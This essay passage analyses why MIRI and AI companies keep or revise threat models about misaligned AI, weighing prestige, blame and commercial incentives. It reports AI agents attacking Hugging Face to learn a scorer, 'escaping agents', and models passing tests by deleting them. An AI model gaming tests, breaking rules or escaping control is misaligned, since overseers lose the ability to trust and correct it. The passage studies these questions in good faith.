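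Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the company's record in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would recognise that point.

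Amodei also calls for laws under which government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models. As Mathur describes the proposal, regulators could block training or release if they found the risk unacceptable. Declaring a danger would still be expensive for the developer, but others could declare it too. Mowshowitz supports outside audits but doubts that written risk reports alone would constrain a company determined to evade them. Regulators would need to run their own tests and examine the models a company uses internally. Otherwise they would be relying on evidence from the company, which has the most to lose if they find a danger.

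## Do the organisational explanations fit AI firms?

Critics attribute developers' views on AI risk to self-interest, and some suspect the same of groups that warn about AI, above all MIRI, the nonprofit that disputed OpenAI's account of gradual progress. They say MIRI devised its threat model before the arrival of large language models (the systems trained on human text that now lead the field) and keeps it because its standing depends on that model.

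### The charge against MIRI

MIRI's threat model has two main premises. Orthogonality is the idea that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a terrible one. Instrumental convergence is the idea that most goals are easier to reach with more resources and nobody able to switch the system off, so systems with very different goals would all seek power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it turns the solar system into counting equipment.

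AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that current models have become good at reasoning without becoming maximisers, which pursue one goal without limit. It argues that their goals are roughly human because they learned mostly by imitating people. Peter Salib, who co-wrote the essay, has also argued that a rational AI might not want to build a more powerful successor, because it couldn't be sure the successor would share its goals.

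Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made a narrower case. He accepted that MIRI had always expected AI to understand what people value, and had thought the hard part would be making it care. But he argued that MIRI had also expected it to be hard to get an explicit function that people could use to rate outcomes as an ordinary person would. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had illustrated this problem with a genie that gets your mother out of a building by throwing her out, and his colleague Nate Soares had used the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which keeps fetching water until the room floods. GPT-4 generally did what people meant and could tell them which outcomes were good or bad, so Barnett concluded that MIRI should now think it somewhat easier to give an AI the right goals.

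*More Was Possible*, Collier's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compared the book with what Yudkowsky had written nearly twenty years earlier. In 2006 he assumed that programmers would design an AI piece by piece, and thought its values would become alien as it rapidly improved itself. The book describes modern AIs as grown through training and predicts alien values because nobody can put the right ones in by hand. Collier objected that Yudkowsky had kept the same conclusion even though the technology had changed completely. She also thought Yudkowsky and Soares used facts about current models when these helped their case and relied on pure reasoning when they didn't.

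Neither Barnett nor Collier accuses MIRI of protecting its standing. jdp comes closer in another review of the book, *jdp reviews IABIED*, accusing Yudkowsky's circle of overinvesting in its own concepts and defending them with "almost unfalsifiable" arguments. The strongest version of the charge is that MIRI became known for one conclusion and has found a new argument for it whenever the old one failed.

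### How MIRI's side replies

Yudkowsky answered Barnett that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. Human values are complicated, and he thinks this makes it hard to get them into an AI's preferences, even if the AI can describe them perfectly. Another defender pointed out that a short program could already dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good, and that nobody thinks this would solve the problem. One commenter replied that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, while developers can build a language model into the system that makes the decisions.

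MIRI's side also made concessions. Barnett quotes a colleague of Yudkowsky's who admits that neither of them expected AI to handle language so well so early. According to a further reply, the success of deep learning, which produces systems that even their makers can't fully interpret, is a large reason for more pessimism, while the central role of language models is a small reason for less. So MIRI's researchers considered the new technology and remained about as worried as before.

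Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, denied that the book's case depends on AI rapidly improving itself, noting that its fictional scenario deliberately uses AIs that can't improve themselves much. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers may know a great deal about spacecraft, but they get only one attempt, because a miss kills everyone. Collier replied in a comment that she had made the book's position sound too extreme, but she still thought the book's scenario made sense only if the first AGI differed radically from earlier systems.

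### Is the model outdated?

An organisation's reasons for keeping a threat model don't show whether the model is outdated, since it can keep a correct model out of vanity or a wrong one after an honest look at the evidence. Barnett himself thought MIRI's current arguments mattered far more than whether its old ones had been mistaken.

Either side can also make accusations about the other's motives. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* prompted a long discussion of claims Yudkowsky made in 2022. One participant accepted that AI companies' employees have an incentive to be too optimistic, but argued that if they were so deluded, MIRI should be decisively beating them in technical debates.

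MIRI's model has held up worst on the speed of AI progress. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but models have spent years in that range. One participant in the 2026 discussion, who had spent a lot of time on MIRI's writing, said that deferring to it would have led to bad predictions. Another cited a 2008 paper that left the speed open and stressed preparing for the fastest plausible case. Planning for that case is reasonable, but many readers evidently took it as a forecast.

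The claim about goals is harder to assess. MIRI's introduction to the subject, *The problem* (2025), still argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. In an exchange in *Max Harms's Shortform*, one side objects that most directions a gun can point also miss the target, but that doesn't show how often someone who aims will hit it. The other side agrees that the number of possible goals proves little by itself, but claims that training aims only weakly at the goals developers want.

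Researchers can study how well training gives models the goals developers intend. In the 2026 discussion, one participant argued that no publicly known technique reliably makes a model pursue the real result and not just the signal that stands for it. Another replied that older models more often passed software tests by deleting them, so developers have at least some influence over which goals models pursue.

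Instrumental convergence has gained some support since an AI Frontiers article said it was hard to imagine GPT-5 obsessively recounting paperclips, like the AI in Bostrom's example. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR thinks they did so mainly to learn how a scorer worked, although most of them already had the right answers. This is uncomfortably close to Bostrom's example, though some agents refused to take part and nobody knows how far the others would have gone. The AI Frontiers article had warned that newer models also learn by being rewarded for correct answers, which might make them less human and more like the AI in older threat models.

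In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a reader of Yudkowsky's 2022 arguments describes finding them intellectually convincing but not quite real until the attack. A vivid event can persuade people without being strong evidence. The attack showed that agents will break rules to pass a test, which is far from showing that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

Harms points out that an AI too weak to take over may behave well simply because misbehaving wouldn't get it what it wants, so good behaviour today is weak evidence of how a stronger system would behave. But if bad behaviour by current AIs should raise confidence in MIRI's threat model, good behaviour has to lower it at least slightly, because otherwise confidence could only rise. Collier's complaint applies to anyone who counts the July attack in full and ignores years of mostly harmless use.

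MIRI's early expectations about speed are outdated, but its wider concern about misaligned goals is not, because some evidence still supports it. The title of Kraus's (2025) review of the same book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, is a fair verdict. Unsettled questions are a good reason to take a danger seriously, but they don't justify MIRI's near certainty about the outcome.

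### What MIRI would lose by changing its mind

MIRI would probably lose some standing if it dropped its threat model. Collier thinks most people in AI safety are there directly or indirectly because of Yudkowsky, whose reputation rests on having warned early.

MIRI has also lost standing by keeping the model. Collier describes it as increasingly isolated within the field it started. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* contrasts it with more moderate groups that try to stay on good terms with universities, companies and governments. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked why a rational donor should choose MIRI when other organisations had changed course after seeing a strategy fail. If prestige keeps MIRI from changing its position, it must be prestige among committed supporters, because the position has lost it respect elsewhere.

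MIRI's history suggests that it can admit mistakes. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to build superintelligence and later turned it against the idea. He was sceptical of neural networks for years and has admitted that he was wrong. Kraus recounts that on 1 April 2022 a co-founder announced, ostensibly as a joke, a new strategy of "death with dignity", saying that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem.

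But MIRI reversed its position on building superintelligence early, when it had little reputation to lose, and its later changes left its main conclusion in place or made it gloomier. That pattern is equally consistent with pressure to protect the conclusion and with a sincere belief that the evidence kept getting worse. MIRI could help outsiders tell the two apart by stating in advance which findings would make it much less worried.

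### The argument from opposed incentives

One argument against the prestige explanation starts from the fact that some AI companies share MIRI's concern about misalignment:

1. Prestige explains why an organisation keeps an old threat model only if its standing depends on that model.
2. AI firms would gain by dropping the model, since it leads them to pay for safeguards and delay products.
3. Some AI firms keep it.
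4. Something other than prestige must therefore sustain the model, and it may be the evidence.

People often give extra weight to a warning from someone with a financial reason not to make it. MIRI invites readers to do this in *The Problem*, where it introduces a quotation from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by noting how many scientists are raising the alarm.

The first premise is true, but it rules out fewer explanations than it seems to. Habit, fear of blame or missing feedback can keep a firm using an outdated threat model even when it has no prestige invested in that model. Some firms do have prestige invested in their threat models. Anthropic, for example, has presented itself as the careful developer, so it would lose part of what distinguishes it from its competitors if it announced that misalignment was no longer worth planning for.

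The third premise is true only of a weaker threat model than MIRI's. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all plan for misaligned systems, but none accepts that building superintelligence with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. A company that accepted this would struggle to explain its own work. Their behaviour is therefore at most evidence that misalignment could be catastrophic.

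### Do warnings pay?

The second premise is the most doubtful, because warnings may be good for business. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes "safety-washing", in which company leaders warn that powerful AI could be catastrophic, present themselves as the right people to build it, and conclude that they must hurry to build it before someone worse does. Unlike tobacco companies, which denied that their product was dangerous, AI companies can use the danger to argue that people should trust them. Warnings also make the product sound powerful, which may interest customers and investors.

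Khlaaf and Myers West make a more political criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a 2025 AI Now Institute paper. They argue that developers and AI safety groups use "speculative 'existential' risks" and a supposed arms race with China to decide for themselves how much risk the public should accept. They contrast this with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of daily life.

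Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with military systems and critical infrastructure, where they think haste will lead to the use of unreliable AI. But their criticism also applies to the safety frameworks, which mostly leave these judgements to the developer. The warnings could still be true, because a company can use a real danger to gain influence over the rules.

Transformer's own reporting complicates the charge that AI firms' warnings are marketing. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching research papers for unflattering implications. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. If warnings sold the product, the communications staff should have welcomed them.

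The two accounts are compatible because companies make different kinds of warning. A chief executive who says that future AI could be dangerous loses little, and may attract worried researchers or gain a say in new regulation. A paper showing that the company's current model has a dangerous flaw can delay a release. Firms would gain by suppressing warnings about their current models, but it isn't clear that they would gain by dropping warnings about future AI.

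A company's statements can be advertising, so what it gives up is better evidence of its beliefs. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed training by six weeks. Shelving a finished model means forgoing revenue, which makes advertising a less likely motive, though it could still have played a part in both decisions.

### Firms with a common origin

Some firms may have acquired the threat model through the people they hired. Transformer reports that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing with bringing them into the field, and that early researchers on AI's goals found jobs at companies such as DeepMind. Transformer's *Book Review* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that Yudkowsky has "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else".

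Researchers at AI companies, at the nonprofits that evaluate their models and at the foundations that fund those nonprofits are often former colleagues, friends or partners. The foundation Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI, and is also Transformer's main funder. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled these ties in good faith, but a small community can still mistake its shared assumptions for independent agreement.

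A common origin doesn't determine what a firm does, though. Elon Musk had warned about AI for years and co-founded OpenAI before he started xAI, yet xAI has loosened its framework without explanation. Meta also quietly narrowed the scope of its framework.

Meta and xAI face much the same competition as Anthropic and can read the same research. If either evidence or commercial pressure alone determined the companies' frameworks, those frameworks would be more alike. The argument from opposed incentives also rests on a selective set of examples, which includes firms that kept a demanding threat model but not those that loosened their rules.

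### How much a firm's belief proves

Suppose a firm has an 80% chance of keeping a threat model if it is sound and a 40% chance if it is unsound. If the firm keeps the model, the odds that it is sound double, because 80% is twice 40%. This should raise an initial probability of 50% to 67%, but one of 10% only to 18%.

The answer depends heavily on how the firm would behave if the model were unsound. These invented cases all start from 50%:

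| Organisation | Chance of keeping a sound model | Chance of keeping an unsound model | Confidence after it keeps the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses a great deal by keeping the model | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% |
| Loses something by keeping it | 0.8 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Gains from making warnings | 0.8 | 0.7 | 53% |
| Depends on the model for its standing | 0.95 | 0.85 | 53% |

If critics are right about MIRI's motives, MIRI belongs in the last row. Its continued belief in the threat model would then give an outsider almost no evidence that the model is correct, but MIRI's bias would not show that the model is wrong.

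A firm that drops the model provides stronger evidence than one that keeps it. With the original figures, a firm would drop the model with probability 0.2 if it were sound and 0.6 if it were unsound, so each firm that drops it cuts the odds that it is sound to a third of their previous value. If two firms keep the model, two drop it and all four decide independently, confidence that it is sound falls from 50% to about 31%. Someone who counted only the two firms that kept it would reach 80%.

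Three firms that kept the model independently would multiply the odds by eight. But if their founders all got the model from the same essays, the three together might provide little more evidence than one.

### What each explanation predicts

The general explanations for outdated threat models make different predictions about how AI firms should revise theirs:

| Explanation | Speed | Direction | Publicity | Evidence for | Evidence against |
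|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Slow until leaders change or peers move | Resists any change that implies an earlier error | Quiet, or presented as clarification | Karnofsky says fear of looking unprincipled made Anthropic's rewrite harder | Nine versions of Anthropic's policy in under three years |
| Blame | Quick to add precautions, slow to remove them | Precautions accumulate | Additions announced, removals hidden | Safeguards for biology stayed after an inconclusive laboratory trial | Three-quarters of the existing commitments that changed were weakened, removed or moved |
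| Routines | Slow, even when evidence is available | Refines plans for familiar threats | No particular bias | OpenAI's staff treated escaping agents as a server fault | Google DeepMind added manipulation before any model was known to have reached the level |
| Missing feedback | Follows incidents, and is faster where tests are quick | Tighter after harm, looser in quiet periods | Incidents force disclosure | OpenAI's new rules after the July attack | Persuasion rules changed in both directions without decisive new evidence |
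| Costly declarations | Thresholds change as models approach them | Expensive duties loosen, cheap reports multiply | New reports prominent, lost duties less so | Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite | OpenAI declared Astra Critical |

The blame explanation fits AI firms worst on the direction of change. It predicts that officials who fear blame will keep every precaution, but AI developers have removed or relaxed many. The Transportation Security Administration could keep its rule about shoes because the rule took up passengers' time rather than its own. An AI company bears much of the burden of its own precautions, so its managers have a reason to remove them. Fear of blame may still protect safeguards against the most frightening threats, such as biological weapons.

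Organisations may avoid declaring a threat when the declaration would oblige them to act. This explanation fits AI firms better, because it shows why Anthropic could publish more about its risks while promising less about what it would do in response. It doesn't show why OpenAI declared Astra Critical. But OpenAI released the model two days later, so the declaration may have constrained the company less than the framework's language suggests.

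Outsiders find publicity harder to judge. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, the AI safety researcher praised Anthropic for making changes to its policy easy to see, but noted that marked-up text was available only for the latest change. He also doubted that Anthropic could rule out dangerous help to amateurs from models weaker than Claude Opus 4. If he was right, the company was more willing to declare a danger for Opus 4 than for its weaker models. That would fit the costly-declaration explanation, but weak tests or honest disagreement could produce the same result.

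Most of the evidence in the table comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish more than their competitors, so a more secretive firm could have worse habits and still appear in fewer rows.

### Youth, competition, turnover and investors

Anthropic was founded in 2021, and the first safety frameworks date from 2023. Few employees have spent a career defending a framework, so concern for reputation should slow revision less at an AI company than it did among infection-control experts. New organisations may even revise too eagerly, as early-career managers do in Prendergast and Stole's theory. But a young firm can start with old assumptions, since its founders may have held their views on misalignment for twenty years, and its security staff may have trained at companies where every intruder was a person.

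Customers compare AI products on price and ability, not on the chance of a rare disaster, so a firm that plans for the wrong threat may not lose business for it. Even severe losses to competitors did not make Polaroid give up a mistaken belief. Among AI firms, competition mostly puts the first firm to declare a danger at a greater disadvantage. It also gives managers an excuse to relax a rule once a rival has done so.

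Staff turnover should help a firm revise its threat model, since a new manager has no earlier assessment to defend. But in AI, the replacement may come from another company or nonprofit in the same small community and share the assumptions of the person who left. Turnover can also leave no one who remembers why a precaution exists, as Vaughan feared at NASA. But former employees can contradict a company publicly, as Miles Brundage did over OpenAI's account of GPT-2, and this makes a hidden mistake more likely to come out.

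AI firms face pressure from investors, which public agencies don't. Investors lose money when a release is delayed, but they can also sue if a company conceals a risk, so they give it reasons both to stay silent about a danger and to declare it. A company has good reason to revise its threat model and say so when investors stand to lose, but investors have much less reason to ask about harm that would fall mainly on strangers.
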